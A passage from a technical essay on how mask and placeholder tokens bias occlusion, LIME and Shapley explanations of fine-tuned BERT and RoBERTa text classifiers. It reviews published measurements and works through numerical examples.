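$$L\bigl(p_c(x)\bigr) - L\bigl(p_c(x_{\setminus i})\bigr) = \underbrace{L\bigl(p_c(x)\bigr) - L(\bar p_c)}_{\text{effect of the word}} + \underbrace{L(\bar p_c) - L\bigl(p_c(x_{\setminus i})\bigr)}_{\text{effect of the mask}}$$

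where $\bar p_c$ is the average output with word $i$ unknown. Missing-word neutrality means that the effect of the mask is zero. For "goalkeeper", where the average was 0.75, the word accounts for about 1.34 of the score of 2.00 and the mask for about 0.65. The split works equally well in probabilities, where 0.17 of the 0.31 belongs to the word and 0.14 to the mask.

Kim and colleagues give a real example in which almost the whole score seems to come from the replacement, although they used the padding token, which normally fills up short inputs, instead of the mask token. A sentiment classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the comma before "great" with the padding token lowered this to 0.890, a drop of 1.75 in log-odds, which is nearly as large as the score of "goalkeeper". Replacing the comma with "a" gave 0.977, and replacing it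 with "not" gave 0.457, but BERT assigned "not" a probability of only 0.002 in that position. If the other likely replacements behave like "a", the average stays close to 0.98 and the comma's own effect is almost zero.

One might object that the split is artificial. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance*, point out that with a single trained model the cause of a drop is unambiguous, because replacing a word changed the prediction. I would grant this. The model has no separate component for the effect of the mask, and anyone who weights the possible words differently will divide the same 2.00 differently. But readers of a heat map want to know about the word, and they can't learn this from an occlusion score without some such reference point. Hase and colleagues make a closely related complaint, that people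 expect a score to reflect what the model learned from data, but it also depends on the model's untrained response to a mask.

### Signs, ranks and flipped decisions

If the mask itself shifts the classifier's output, the harm depends on whether the shift is the same for every word. In an invented example, a two-class classifier calls the review "The acting is great and the music is fine, but the opening is slow" positive with log-odds of 2.0, a probability of 0.88. The table gives scores for four of the review's words, first if every mask pushes the output 0.5 towards negative and then if the push varies by position.

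| Masked word | Effect of the word | Score with a push of 0.5 | Varying push | Score with the varying push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| fine | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| the | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| slow | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

With the constant push, "the" appears to matter although it has no effect. The score for "slow" changes sign, so a heat map would show the word as a reason for calling the review positive. The words are still ranked correctly, because every score has risen by the same amount.

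Hase and colleagues describe a case in which the push must be constant. Suppose someone fine-tunes BERT on a sentiment dictionary, so that every document is a single word. Masking the word always produces the same input, one mask token, so every score for "positive" subtracts the same number. The words are ranked correctly whatever that number is, but it also sets the boundary between words that count for "positive" and words that count against it. No training example determined the number. According to Hase and colleagues, it depends largely on choices made before training and on settings such as the random seed.

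Even a constant push can spoil the ranking if a program sorts words by the size of their scores and ignores the signs. Without the push, "slow" has a size of 0.3 and ranks above "the", which has a size of 0. With it, the sizes become 0.2 and 0.5, so "slow" ranks below "the". The push also distorts comparisons between documents. In a review that the classifier calls negative, a push towards negative lowers every score by 0.5, so a word as influential as "great" would score 0.7 there instead of 1.7. Someone who averaged scores over many reviews might conclude that the classifier relies on single words more for praise than for criticism.

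The varying push is worse because "the" now scores higher than "fine", 0.9 against 0.5. The push still averages 0.5 over the four words, but subtracting 0.5 from each score would leave "the" above "fine". To restore the order, we would need to know the push at each position.

When several words are masked, the masks' own effects can add up and flip the decision. If the mask token had no effect of its own, masking "great" and "fine" would lower the log-odds by 1.6, from 2.0 to 0.4, and the review would remain positive with a probability of 0.60. If each mask also lowers the log-odds by 0.5, the total drop is 2.6, the probability of "positive" falls to 0.35, and the decision becomes negative. Neither word flips the decision alone, so a search like Martens and Provost's would report the pair as an explanation, even though losing the two words would not have changed the decision. Masking five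 words that have no effect, such as "the" and "is", would also flip it.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, observed something close to this extreme in ResNet-50, an image classifier. When they blacked out the regions that LIME had scored highest, the predictions changed about as quickly as when they blacked out random regions.

The effect on Shapley values depends on how the pushes combine. If each mask adds 0.5, every word's Shapley value and occlusion score rise by 0.5. If a single mask produces the whole push and further masks add nothing, each occlusion score still rises by 0.5, but each Shapley value rises by only about 0.04, because the 0.5 is divided among all 14 words of the review. A push that appears only when many words are masked leaves one-word scores unchanged but distorts Shapley values and LIME.

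### Measuring the shift over many documents

Jain and colleagues introduced the term missingness bias for a systematic shift in predictions caused by how features are removed rather than by the loss of their information. They blacked out half of each picture at random and counted how often ResNet-50 predicted each class. The predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, presumably because scattered black squares make a picture look like one of these.

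They summarized the shift by the entropy of these frequencies, which is highest when a classifier predicts all classes equally often. Balasubramanian and Feizi used the same measure. It suits collections in which the classes are equally common. In an unbalanced collection, the entropy can stay the same even if the predictions reverse completely. For example, a change from 80% positive and 20% negative to 20% positive and 80% negative leaves it at 0.50.

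Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, a paper on correcting the bias, instead compare the two sets of frequencies directly. If $q_k$ is the share of complete documents that the classifier assigns to class $k$, and $q'_k$ the share after random masking, their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q' \,\|\, q) = \sum_k q'_k \ln \frac{q'_k}{q_k}$$

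It is zero if the frequencies are the same and grows as they move apart. If a classifier divides complete reviews 50/50 and masked ones 80/20, the result is

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.376 - 0.183 = 0.19$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The reversal that entropy missed scores 0.83.

The measure can find bias in a neutral mask token because it counts only the top class of each document and ignores its probability. Suppose a collection is 60% positive and 40% negative, and an ideal classifier labels complete reviews correctly and with near certainty. If its mask token has missing-word neutrality, then with every word masked it should give each review a 0.60 probability of being positive, since the only information left is how common the classes are. The average probabilities have not changed, but the top class is now "positive" for every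 review. The frequencies therefore go from 60/40 to 100/0, and the measured bias is $\ln(1/0.6)$, or 0.51 nats. This is much more than in the 80/20 case, even though the mask token here is neutral.

Partial masking causes the same false alarm on a smaller scale. If random masking removes all the evidence from half the reviews in each class and leaves the other half as clear as before, the ideal classifier labels 80% of all the reviews positive and scores 0.09. Sridhar and colleagues masked up to nine tenths of the words in their tests on text, so heavy masking is a realistic case. With two balanced classes, the measure is unstable instead. If every word is masked, an output of 0.51 for positive rather than 0.50 puts every review in the positive class and can raise the score from zero to 0.69.

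The measure can also miss a real bias. Suppose masking "the" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.60 in every positive review and changes nothing in the negative ones. No review changes its top class, so the measure stays at zero, even though "the" gets an occlusion score of 0.35 in every positive review.

A simple fix is to replace the predicted classes in the formula with average probabilities, which turns it into a measure of class-balance neutrality. The ideal classifier then scores zero at any masking rate, and the change from 0.95 to 0.60 affects the score. Sridhar and colleagues note that their measure can't be differentiated because it counts top classes, and they leave smoother versions to future work. Using average probabilities would also make the measure differentiable.

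Errors that cancel out, as in the altered toy example, would still go unnoticed. Detecting them requires comparing the output with a mask to the average output at individual positions. This takes one run of the classifier for each plausible word, and the average is accurate only if the words are weighted correctly. A BERT pretrained on books and Wikipedia may misjudge which words are likely in a film review or a football report, and its error would then be mistaken for an effect of the mask token.

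## Why a fine-tuned BERT may read the mask as evidence

A developer could reasonably expect BERT's mask token to be nearly neutral without any special training. The argument goes like this:

1. Pretraining taught BERT that the mask token stands for an unknown word.
2. Fine-tuning leaves this intact.
3. The classification layer treats an unknown word as an average one.

Each of these claims is only partly true. If they were all fully true, the model would give the sentence with "goalkeeper" masked a Sports probability of 0.75, the average over the words that fit the gap, instead of 0.61.

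### Guessing a word is not ignoring it

BERT did learn a good deal about masked positions. It uses the final vector at a masked position to compute a probability for every word in its vocabulary, so that vector has to encode which words are likely there. Kim and colleagues found these probabilities good enough to use as weights in their averages.

To predict a masked word well, BERT has to extract as much as it can about the word from the surrounding text. After "The club sold its", the vector at the mask may end up close to that of "striker", and the positions that attend to it then receive some information suggesting sport. This isn't necessarily an error, because the average over likely words would also suggest sport. But the masked-word loss depends only on the predictions, so it doesn't train BERT on how strongly a mask should affect a summary of the whole document. BERT's CLS vector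 was trained on some masked text, since next-sentence prediction used the same partly masked input. RoBERTa was pretrained without that task, so no part of its pretraining loss used the corresponding vector directly.

BERT also saw few masks at a time during pretraining. At a rate of 12%, a 400-token article has 48 mask tokens on average. If each token is masked independently, the standard deviation is 6.5, so an article with 200 masks is more than 23 standard deviations above the average. BERT will never have seen such an article in pretraining, but computing LIME or Shapley explanations routinely produces them. Madsen and colleagues point out that tests of explanations go further, masking anywhere from 0% to 100% of the tokens.

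An unknown word is also harder to guess in a mostly masked document than in a complete sentence. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ExLM*, trained encoders at several masking rates and measured the entropy of their guesses. With 15% of tokens masked, the entropy was 2.78 bits, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely words. With 78.9% masked, it was 7.26 bits, or about 150 words. An ordinary BERT has not been trained at the higher rate, so its guesses there are probably worse as well as less certain.

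Other encoders were trained with different amounts of masking. In UltraBERT's training, one sequence in five had half its tokens masked, which should help it handle heavily masked documents. The main network of DeBERTaV3 never received a mask token, so the first step of the argument does not hold for that model.

### What fine-tuning does to an absent token

Standard fine-tuning barely changes the mask token's vector. No training example contains the token, so the loss does not depend on its vector and the gradient is zero. Only weight decay changes the vector, by shrinking all weights slightly at every step. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) used a learning rate of at most 0.00002, a weight decay of 0.01, batches of 16 and three passes through the data. On the 120,000 articles of AG News, these settings would give 22,500 steps and shrink the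 vector by less than half a percent.

The layers that process the vector do change, however, and they change to suit documents without masks. Mosbach and colleagues measured how much this weakens BERT's ability to predict masked words. They fine-tuned a 24-layer BERT on RTE, a small collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. They then measured its perplexity on masked words in Wikipedia text, which rises as the probabilities of the correct words fall. Perplexity rose only a little in three successful runs, but much more in three failed runs, which ended no more accurate than always choosing the most common class. The damage was in the upper layers in both cases, and restoring the original weights in about ten of them was often enough to recover the lost ability.

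This is fairly good evidence that a fine-tuned BERT still recognizes a gap. But RTE has only about 2,500 training examples, so three passes take about 470 steps, compared with 22,500 for AG News. The upper layers are also the last to shape the CLS vector before the classifier uses it. Mosbach and colleagues see no clear reason to preserve the ability to fill gaps after fine-tuning, but explaining a classifier by masking words would be one.

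The fine-tuning task also affects what information BERT keeps. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) trained simple classifiers on BERT's internal vectors to detect whether someone had swapped two neighbouring words. After fine-tuning on the sentiment of film reviews, accuracy from the CLS vector fell by 4.6 points in the upper layers and 1.0 in the lower ones. After fine-tuning on judgments of grammar, it rose by 4.7 points in the upper layers. The network apparently needs to keep little information about word order to classify sentiment, and it needs to keep no more about gaps.

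Further training doesn't have to make BERT worse at predicting masked words if it includes that task. In *BERTnesia* (2021), two models trained further on this task with texts from question-answering and search collections had a lower loss on masked words than the original BERT.

### A classifier of single words

Hase and colleagues' example of a BERT fine-tuned on single words from a sentiment dictionary reduces the problem to one number, the output for a lone mask token. If $f$ is the probability of "positive", the score of a word $w$ is

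$$s(w) = f(w) - f(\text{[MASK]})$$

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the classifier twice, with different random seeds, and both resulting models give every word the same probability but respond differently to the mask token, which the dictionary doesn't contain.

| Word | Probability of "positive" in both runs | Score if the mask gets 0.35 | Score if the mask gets 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
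| decent | 0.62 | 0.27 | −0.13 |
| awful | 0.02 | −0.33 | −0.73 |

The two classifiers give the same output for any text made up of dictionary words, yet "decent" counts towards "positive" in one and against it in the other.

$f(\text{[MASK]})$ depends on the random seed and on what Hase and colleagues call the model prior, the tendencies a network has before it sees the labelled data. The seed determines the starting weights of the new classification layer and the order of the training examples. It also affects ordinary predictions, but there the labels limit how much two runs can differ.

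They call the resulting explanations socially misaligned, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect. Jacovi and Goldberg had in mind models that select a few words and then predict from those words alone. A reader assumes the model based its decision on the selected words, though it may have reached the decision first and selected the words afterwards. Similarly, a reader who sees "decent" marked as negative will assume the classifier learned this from the training data, when the cause may be the random seed.

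They reached this argument by rejecting a more common one, that when inputs are unfamiliar, nobody can tell whether accuracy dropped because of the lost information or the unfamiliarity. They concede that the cause is clear for any one trained model, and that a model trained on masked inputs would be a different model. The occlusion score for "decent" therefore correctly describes the classifier, and the objection is to how readers will interpret it. The same objection applies to comprehensiveness and similar measures of faithfulness.

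It is less clear how much this matters for a real document. When one word of a 400-word article is masked, the other 399 remain, and the labelled data did teach the classifier how to respond to them. The model prior of a fine-tuned BERT also includes what it learned from billions of words of text with gaps, so it is hardly arbitrary. The thought experiment proves that fine-tuning does not determine $f(\text{[MASK]})$, but gives no estimate of how widely the value varies from one seed to the next.

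### What survives from pretraining

Madsen and colleagues think it likely that fine-tuning makes a model forget the mask token, but they say that pretrained models have "partial support for token masking". Their results with RoBERTa suggest that models can forget the token only partly. Their statistical test checks whether a model's internal vectors for masked documents look like those for familiar ones, and only models fine-tuned with masks passed it consistently. For BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions, they suspect that the model fine-tuned without masks had not completely forgotten the token, because the training set has only 7,542 examples. They did not test this by varying the size of the training set, and their statistical test does not measure whether the predictions are right.

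A comparison by Hase and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They removed random tokens from film-review sentences by replacing them with the mask token or setting their vectors to zero. BERT's pretraining had included mask tokens, but its fine-tuning had included neither replacement. Accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero vectors than with mask tokens. The most natural explanation is that BERT kept some of its pretrained ability to handle masks after fine-tuning. This makes the mask token less disruptive than a zero vector, but not necessarily neutral, since a classifier's probabilities can shift while it still chooses the right class.

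### An average vector does not give an average output

Even if BERT guesses perfectly and fine-tuning preserves this, the classifier's output may differ from the average over the possible words. If a mask shifts each raw score by the average of the shifts that the possible words would cause, the classifier averages log-odds instead of probabilities. In the earlier example of two equally likely words that give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.50, the output would be 0.91 rather than the 0.745 that missing-word neutrality requires.

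BERT's layers are nonlinear, so it could learn to produce 0.745 rather than blend in this way. But it would have to learn this from labeled masked documents, and ordinary fine-tuning uses none.

It is also doubtful whether BERT represents a mask as a blend of words at all. Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, argue that the vectors of mask tokens extend into directions that the vectors of words do not use. They fed a pretrained 12-layer RoBERTa about 5 million tokens of text, once with 15% of the tokens masked and once complete. For each layer, they then counted how many of the 768 possible directions they needed to account for 90% of the variation among the vectors:

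$$\mathrm{rank}_{0.9}(H) = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{768}\sigma_i^2} \geq 0.9\right\}$$

Here $H$ is the table of all vectors in a layer, and $\sigma_i^2$ measures how much they vary along the $i$-th direction, counting from the largest. The complete text needed fewer directions than the masked text in almost every layer, and the gap was wider in the deeper ones. The gap was also notable with BERT's mixture of masked, random and unchanged tokens. Later pretraining may rely on masks even more. *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (2022) recommends dropping the mixture, because masks alone gave better results on most tasks, though not on film-review sentiment.

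### Why masks might need directions of their own

Meng and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. Before the first layer, all mask tokens have the same token vector and differ only in position, so their vectors span few directions. After the last layer, these vectors have to produce different word probabilities for a huge variety of contexts, which requires many directions. The number of directions must therefore grow as the vectors pass through the network.

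Now suppose that in every layer the mask vectors were only combinations of word vectors. Attention computes weighted averages, so it would keep averaging within the same set, and repeated averaging pulls vectors together. If $R^l$ is what remains of the word vectors in layer $l$ after subtracting the single vector closest to all of them, the proof obtains the bound

$$\|R^l\| \leq 4\epsilon\,\|R^{l-1}\|^3$$

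where $\epsilon$ depends on the attention weights and on how the mask vectors combine the word vectors. As the layers go by, the remainder shrinks towards zero, the word vectors become nearly identical, and so do the mask vectors. But the mask vectors have to become more varied. In at least one layer, then, they must contain a direction that no combination of word vectors can supply.

The proof has gaps. The bound forces the remainder to shrink only if $4\epsilon\|R^{l-1}\|^2$ is less than 1, so the vectors must already be fairly close together. The proof also leaves out the feed-forward part of each layer and the residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so work against the collapse. Meng and colleagues acknowledge the omission but say that in practice these parts do not prevent the problem. Their evidence is the measurement on RoBERTa, which is more convincing than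 the theorem, since the theorem doesn't establish how large the extra component is.

To find out whether the extra directions do any harm, they pretrained MAE-LM, an encoder that receives only the visible words and never the mask tokens. A small second network receives the masks and predicts the missing words, and is discarded after pretraining. MAE-LM averaged 86.1 on the GLUE tests, against 85.2 for a RoBERTa pretrained in the same way. On SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering test, it gave exactly the right answer in 81.1% of cases, against 78.3% for RoBERTa. On film-review sentiment the difference was only 0.1 points. After fine-tuning on MultiNLI, MAE-LM's word vectors still used more directions than RoBERTa's, so fine-tuning had not simply brought RoBERTa's unused directions into use. *Enhancing DNA Foundation Models to Address Masking Inefficiencies* proposes a similar design for models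 of genetic sequences.

In a variant of the experiment, the encoder did receive mask tokens, but the second network got the plain mask vector instead of the encoder's output at those positions, so the encoder no longer had to store its predictions there. The GLUE average was 85.9, most of the way to 86.1. Mask tokens seem to use up capacity mainly because the encoder has to turn them into predictions.

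### From unused directions to labels

None of these experiments measured how a classifier responds to a masked document. The components of a mask vector that no word shares might push the output towards Sports or Business, or have no effect. Neutrality requires some separation between the mask and real words, because a network can't treat a mask as an unknown word unless it can distinguish masks from known words.

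The finding does explain how fine-tuning can leave a response almost unchanged. If a layer's weights $W$ turn a vector $h$ into $Wh$, a step of plain gradient descent changes $W$ by a multiple of $\delta h^\top$, where $\delta$ depends on the error. If a direction $u$ is at right angles to every $h$ in the training documents, then $h^\top u$ is zero and $Wu$ does not change. This is only approximately true with BERT's usual optimizer, Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. BERT's own layers therefore respond to such a direction roughly as they did after pretraining, which trained them to guess words, and the new classification layer's response stays close to its random starting value.

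The random part may be small. The weights of a new classification layer typically start with a standard deviation of about 0.02. If a mask moved the CLS vector by a distance of 5, entirely in unused directions, the difference between two topics' raw scores would typically change by about 0.14, compared with a score of 2.00 for "goalkeeper" on the same scale. If two seeds lead to very different responses, the cause is more likely to be how training changed the rest of the network.

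Some classifiers do receive the mask token during fine-tuning. In prompt-based fine-tuning, a developer might add "It was [MASK]." to every film review and train the network to fill the gap with "great" or "terrible". Meng and colleagues suggest that this lets the network use more of its dimensions. The token in this prompt marks where the answer goes, however. Masking a word of the review adds a second mask token with a different purpose, and the training examples still don't determine how it should affect the prediction.

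### Mask tokens in newer models

Work by Zheng and colleagues qualifies the idea that mask tokens themselves harm an encoder. Masking normally both adds artificial tokens and destroys information. To separate these two effects, they repeated every token several times before masking. With eight copies and 78.9% of them masked, all copies of a word disappear in only 15% of cases ($0.789^8 \approx 0.15$). They pretrained encoders this way and fine-tuned them on MultiNLI.

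| Copies of each token | Tokens masked | Words lost completely | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 83.6% |
| 8 | 78.9% | 15% | 82.8% |
| 1 | 78.9% | 78.9% | 79.6% |

Using five times as many mask tokens lowered the score by 0.8 points, and losing more words lowered it by a further 3.2. An encoder can evidently cope with many masks if it has trained on them. But the test documents had no masks, so these figures, like MAE-LM's GLUE scores, show how masks in training affect ordinary accuracy, not how a mask in a document affects a prediction.

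Whether masks and words occupy separate regions depends on the training objective. *Exploring Unsupervised Pretraining Objectives for Machine Translation* (2021) examined encoders that pass their vectors to a second network, which reconstructs the text. Masked and real tokens were still separate in the last layer. When the encoder also had to predict the hidden words itself, as BERT does, the two groups became indistinguishable. This seems to contradict Meng and colleagues, who found the widest gap in the deeper layers. Both results can hold if the groups overlap in most directions and differ in a few, since a visual comparison could easily miss those few.

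The most recent evidence comes from diffusion language models, which write text by replacing a row of mask tokens step by step. In *Elastic-dLLM* (2026), the internal vectors of masks and of finished words formed two clearly separate clusters, and the masks attended mainly to one another. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) added extra mask tokens to the input of two such models, LLaDA and Dream. LLaDA's performance fell by up to 23 points in its basic version and 27 in its instruction-trained version. Adding dots instead lowered it by at most 3 and 10 points, so input length can't explain most of the loss. In Dream, masks and dots had largely similar effects. Neither model is a classifier, but both were trained far more heavily on masks than BERT, and the two still respond to masks differently.

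## Measurements of how masked inputs change predictions

The simplest experiment on a mask token is to give a classifier a text made up only of mask tokens. Madsen and colleagues did this on 16 datasets with the 125-million and 355-million-parameter versions of RoBERTa, repeating the training with five random seeds. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models did worse on fully masked text than a program that always gives the most common answer.

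### Why the most common class is the floor

With every word masked, the only information left is the number of tokens. Length usually reveals little about the label, so the best strategy is to always choose the most common class. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, this gives 62% accuracy. A classifier can do better if length predicts the label, but it need not do worse. If the mask token had empty-document neutrality, the classifier would reach this accuracy automatically. If its average probability of "yes" is about 0.62, it would give the masked text 0.62 as well and answer "yes".

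The floor depends on the collection and on the metric Madsen and colleagues use for it. The table shows seven of the 16 collections, with the smaller RoBERTa's score on complete text for comparison.

| Collection | Task | Part they mask | Measure | Floor | Complete text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | sentiment of film-review sentences | everything | accuracy | 51% | 94% |
| IMDB | sentiment of film reviews | everything | macro F1 | 33% | 95% |
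| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | everything | Matthews correlation | 0% | 59% |
| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions | the passage | accuracy | 62% | 80% |
| MRPC | whether two sentences mean the same | first sentence | macro F1 | 41% | 86% |
| MNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | first sentence | accuracy | 35% | 87% |
| RTE | same as MNLI | first sentence | accuracy | 47% | 75% |

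Macro F1 scores each class by how many of its texts the model identifies and how many of the model's labels for it are correct, then averages the scores across classes. Half of the IMDB reviews are positive, so always predicting "positive" scores 67% for that class and 0% for the other, an average of 33%. Random guessing would give about 50%, so this floor is easy to reach. RTE also has two classes, but its floor is below 50%, presumably because the most common class in the training texts makes up slightly less than half of the test texts.

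Only five of the 16 collections consist of single texts. In the other eleven, the model reads a pair of texts and Madsen and colleagues mask one of them, so in BoolQ, for example, the question stays visible. The unmasked text can only raise the attainable score, so the lower bound still holds. Strictly, though, only the single-text collections test whether an empty document is neutral.

### Accuracy does not show which label the masks favour

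Suppose a sentiment classifier gives every fully masked review a 0.99 probability of being positive. If half the reviews are positive, its accuracy is 50%, the same as with a neutral mask token, so accuracy does not detect that masking shifts predictions toward positive.

In a dataset with unbalanced classes, pushing predictions towards one class can lower accuracy, but only if that class is a less common one. On BoolQ, a model that always answered "no" would score 38%, while one that always answered "yes" would score 62%, however overconfident it was. The direction of the push may also vary with the random seed. If three of five training runs produce a model that always answers "no" and two produce one that always answers "yes", the average accuracy is 48%, well below the 62% from always giving the more common answer, even though masks don't consistently favour either answer.

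Madsen and colleagues present their scores in charts and do not report which labels the models chose. For single texts, a score below the floor means that the classifier often chose a class other than the most common one, so its mask token is not neutral for empty documents. The score doesn't show how large the shift is or, with more than two classes, which class the predictions shift toward. It also doesn't show how the classifier responds to one mask among 400 words.

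### A statistical test for unfamiliar inputs

For partly masked text, nobody knows what the right accuracy would be, since hiding half of the words should cost something. Madsen and colleagues therefore relied on the statistical test of internal vectors mentioned earlier. It is called MaSF (Max-Simes-Fisher), and Matan and colleagues developed it for image models. It works in five steps:

1. For each layer and each of the 768 numbers that make up a vector, a program finds the largest value anywhere in the document. Twelve layers give 9,216 such maxima.
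2. It ranks each maximum among the corresponding maxima for a set of reference documents. If only 1% of the reference documents have a value that high, the p-value is 0.01. Unusually low values count in the same way.
3. It combines the 768 p-values of a layer with Simes's method, which sorts them, multiplies the $i$-th smallest by $768/i$ and keeps the lowest result.
4. It combines the layers with Fisher's method, which adds up $-2\ln p$. Several slightly unusual layers can then raise the alarm together.
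5. It applies Simes's method once more, to all the documents in the test set. A final p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence that the masked documents are out-of-distribution.

Simes's method guards against false alarms when combining p-values. With four p-values of 0.01, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90, it multiplies them by 4, 2, 4/3 and 1 and takes the lowest product, 0.04. With 768 p-values, a single 0.01 becomes 7.68 and no longer matters, because about eight of the 768 will be that low by chance.

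The reference documents come from the validation set, which Madsen and colleagues treat the same way as the training set. For a model fine-tuned with masks, the reference documents therefore contain masks, which helps explain why only these models passed consistently. In the test documents, the program masked the words an explanation had ranked highest.

BoolQ was the exception among the ordinary models, but its small training set can't be the whole explanation. Madsen and colleagues single out only BoolQ, although the training sets of MRPC (2,934 examples), RTE (1,992) and CB (200, also sentence pairs) are smaller. They also make no exception for BoolQ when they report that ordinary fine-tuning leaves models below the floor. If both results hold, the BoolQ model's answers on masked passages were worse than a constant guess even though its internal vectors for those passages resembled the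 ones it normally produces.

That combination is possible because MaSF does not use the predictions. The test can also raise false alarms. On bAbI-2, a set of short artificial stories with questions, models fine-tuned with masks failed the test at 100% masking even though their answers were as accurate as expected. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the reference set, in which masking rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so few documents were fully masked.

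Taking the maximum over a document probably also makes the test less sensitive to a single mask, because one unusual vector among 400 changes the maximum only where it exceeds all the others. MaSF therefore suits the heavy masking of LIME and Shapley values better than it suits one-word scores. Passing the test does not establish neutrality in any of the three senses, since they all concern the output.

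### Replacing words until the label changes

In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) masked the words of a text one after another until the predicted label changed. They ranked the words by integrated gradients, which adds up how sensitive the classifier is to a word's vector as the vector grows from zero to its full size, and masked them in that order.

The masking experiment replaced words with [UNK], the token that BERT's tokenizer uses for text it cannot build from its vocabulary. Pretraining did not teach BERT to treat this token as a gap to fill. RoBERTa's tokenizer can build any text from single bytes, so its unknown-word token hardly ever occurs in training. The experiment shows how classifiers respond to a placeholder, and a mask token might have worked better.

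One example is a phrase from a positive film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words". The last two columns of the table show the published probabilities converted to log-odds.

| Words replaced | Probability of "positive" | Log-odds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.1% | 4.70 | |
| beautiful | 97.6% | 3.71 | −1.00 |
| beautiful, images | 96.4% | 3.29 | −0.42 |
| beautiful, images, solemn | 71.7% | 0.93 | −2.36 |
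| the same and "the" | 86.0% | 1.82 | +0.89 |
| the same and "and" | 94.8% | 2.90 | +1.09 |

Masking the informative words lowers the probability, but then masking "the" and "and" raises it. When only "words" is still visible, the probability is nearly as high as it was before "beautiful" was masked. If these changes were read as word scores, the last two would mean that "the" and "and" had each counted against a positive label about as strongly as "beautiful" had counted for it.

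The rise may come from how this classifier treats "words", or very short texts, rather than from the placeholder pushing the output towards "positive". When Crothers and colleagues deleted the other words instead of replacing them, the single word "words" received 94.6%, almost the same figure as with placeholders. The two methods differ most clearly partway through the removals. With "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" deleted, the probability was 88.0%, against 71.7% with all three replaced. In log-odds the gap is 1.06, more than the effect of replacing "beautiful". The same three words are missing in both cases, so at least one of the two figures must reflect something besides their loss.

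### Texts whose label never changes

In that example the label stayed positive throughout. To see how common this is, Crothers and colleagues examined eight classifiers, a BERT and a RoBERTa for each of four collections: SST-2, toxic comments from Wikipedia, toxic comments from news sites (Civil Comments), and tweets about climate change. They drew 1,600 texts, 200 per classifier.

They report a fidelity score, which is 1 minus the average share of tokens replaced before the label changes. A text whose label never changes counts as 100% replaced. The last column of the table excludes these texts from the average, which is possible because their number is known.

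| Collection | Model | Macro F1 | Label never changed | Tokens replaced before a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT | 91.0 | 35.0% | 24% |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 92.0 | 35.5% | 29% |
| Wikipedia | BERT | 90.3 | 9.0% | 67% |
| Wikipedia | RoBERTa | 90.7 | 86.0% | 16% |
| Civil Comments | BERT | 83.6 | 88.0% | 14% |
| Civil Comments | RoBERTa | 83.0 | 94.0% | 17% |
| Climate tweets | BERT | 65.0 | 5.5% | 28% |
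| Climate tweets | RoBERTa | 74.6 | 14.0% | 16% |

The two Wikipedia classifiers are almost equally accurate on complete comments, but one kept its label throughout masking for 9% of the texts and the other for 86%. With 200 texts per classifier, sampling error can explain only a few percentage points of that gap.

About 91% of the comments in this collection are not toxic. If the mask token were neutral, a fully masked comment would get the average probabilities, and the classifier would label it "not toxic". Masking would therefore change the label of toxic comments but usually not of harmless ones. RoBERTa comes close to this. The label changed for 14% of texts, after an average of 16% of their tokens had been masked, as one would expect of toxic comments that lose a few insults.

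BERT's figures suggest the reverse. Its label changed for 91% of the texts, so even if every toxic comment was among them, at least four fifths of all the texts must have changed from "not toxic" to "toxic". The label typically changed only after two thirds of the tokens had been replaced. It looks as if each placeholder pushes the prediction slightly towards "toxic" and these effects add up. Of all these results, this is the closest to showing a shift towards a particular label.

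The experiment does not properly test class-balance neutrality, because the program chose which words to remove based on their content. It first removed the words that counted most for the current label, so the remaining words of a harmless comment may have looked more toxic than a random selection of its words would.

Caution is also needed when masking single words. In an example from Crothers and colleagues, a BERT classifier assigns the topic World to an AG News story about a recall vote against Venezuela's president Chávez. Replacing "vote" with either the placeholder or "election" changes the topic to Business, which means the placeholder isn't necessarily at fault. An average over the words that fit the gap would include "election", so some movement towards Business is correct.

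### How far the vectors move

Crothers and colleagues suspected that unfamiliar inputs caused the erratic results. They represented each text by the average of its token vectors in the second-to-last layer and tracked how a collection's centre moved as they replaced more words. When the number of replaced words reached half the average text length, the centre for the climate tweets had moved by 0.46 in BERT and 0.34 in RoBERTa, on a scale based on cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. The texts' vectors also became more alike, presumably because more and more of each text was the same token.

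Text length made a large difference. Replacing two tokens moved the vectors of the SST-2 texts, which averaged about 12 tokens, outside the region of the ordinary texts on a two-dimensional map. It had little effect on the Wikipedia comments, which averaged 97 tokens. On these comments, RoBERTa's vectors moved less than BERT's, which may explain why RoBERTa's labels changed so rarely.

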